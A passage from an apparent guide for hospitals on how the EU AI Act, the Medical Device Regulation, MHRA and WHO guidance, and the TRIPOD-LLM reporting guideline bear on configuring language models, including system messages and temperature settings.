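The Act also treats an organisation as the provider, with heavier duties, if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital could do this by writing "you are a triage nurse" in a system message and putting the resulting system into service. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so hospitals need to check which date applies to them.

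The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation imposes separate obligations. It counts software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A system message may show what the hospital intends the model to do, so it can matter legally in the EU, though the temperature setting probably doesn't.

The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, notes that language models can respond differently to the same prompt. The workshop behind the report recommended updating official guidance so that makers of AI-based devices consider errors such as hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. These recommendations concern accuracy more than fairness between the sexes.

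In 2024, the World Health Organization issued guidance for governments and developers on large multimodal models, which include many current chatbots. The guidance recommends independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by user group. These audits would help a hospital choose a model, but the hospital would still have to test its own configuration.

TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for health studies that use language models, deals with settings most directly. Researchers following it should describe their prompts and the settings used to generate the model's answers, including temperature. Tsintsiper and colleagues followed it. The guideline applies to research papers and doesn't bind hospitals, but a hospital could use its checklist as a starting point for the configuration record in step 4.
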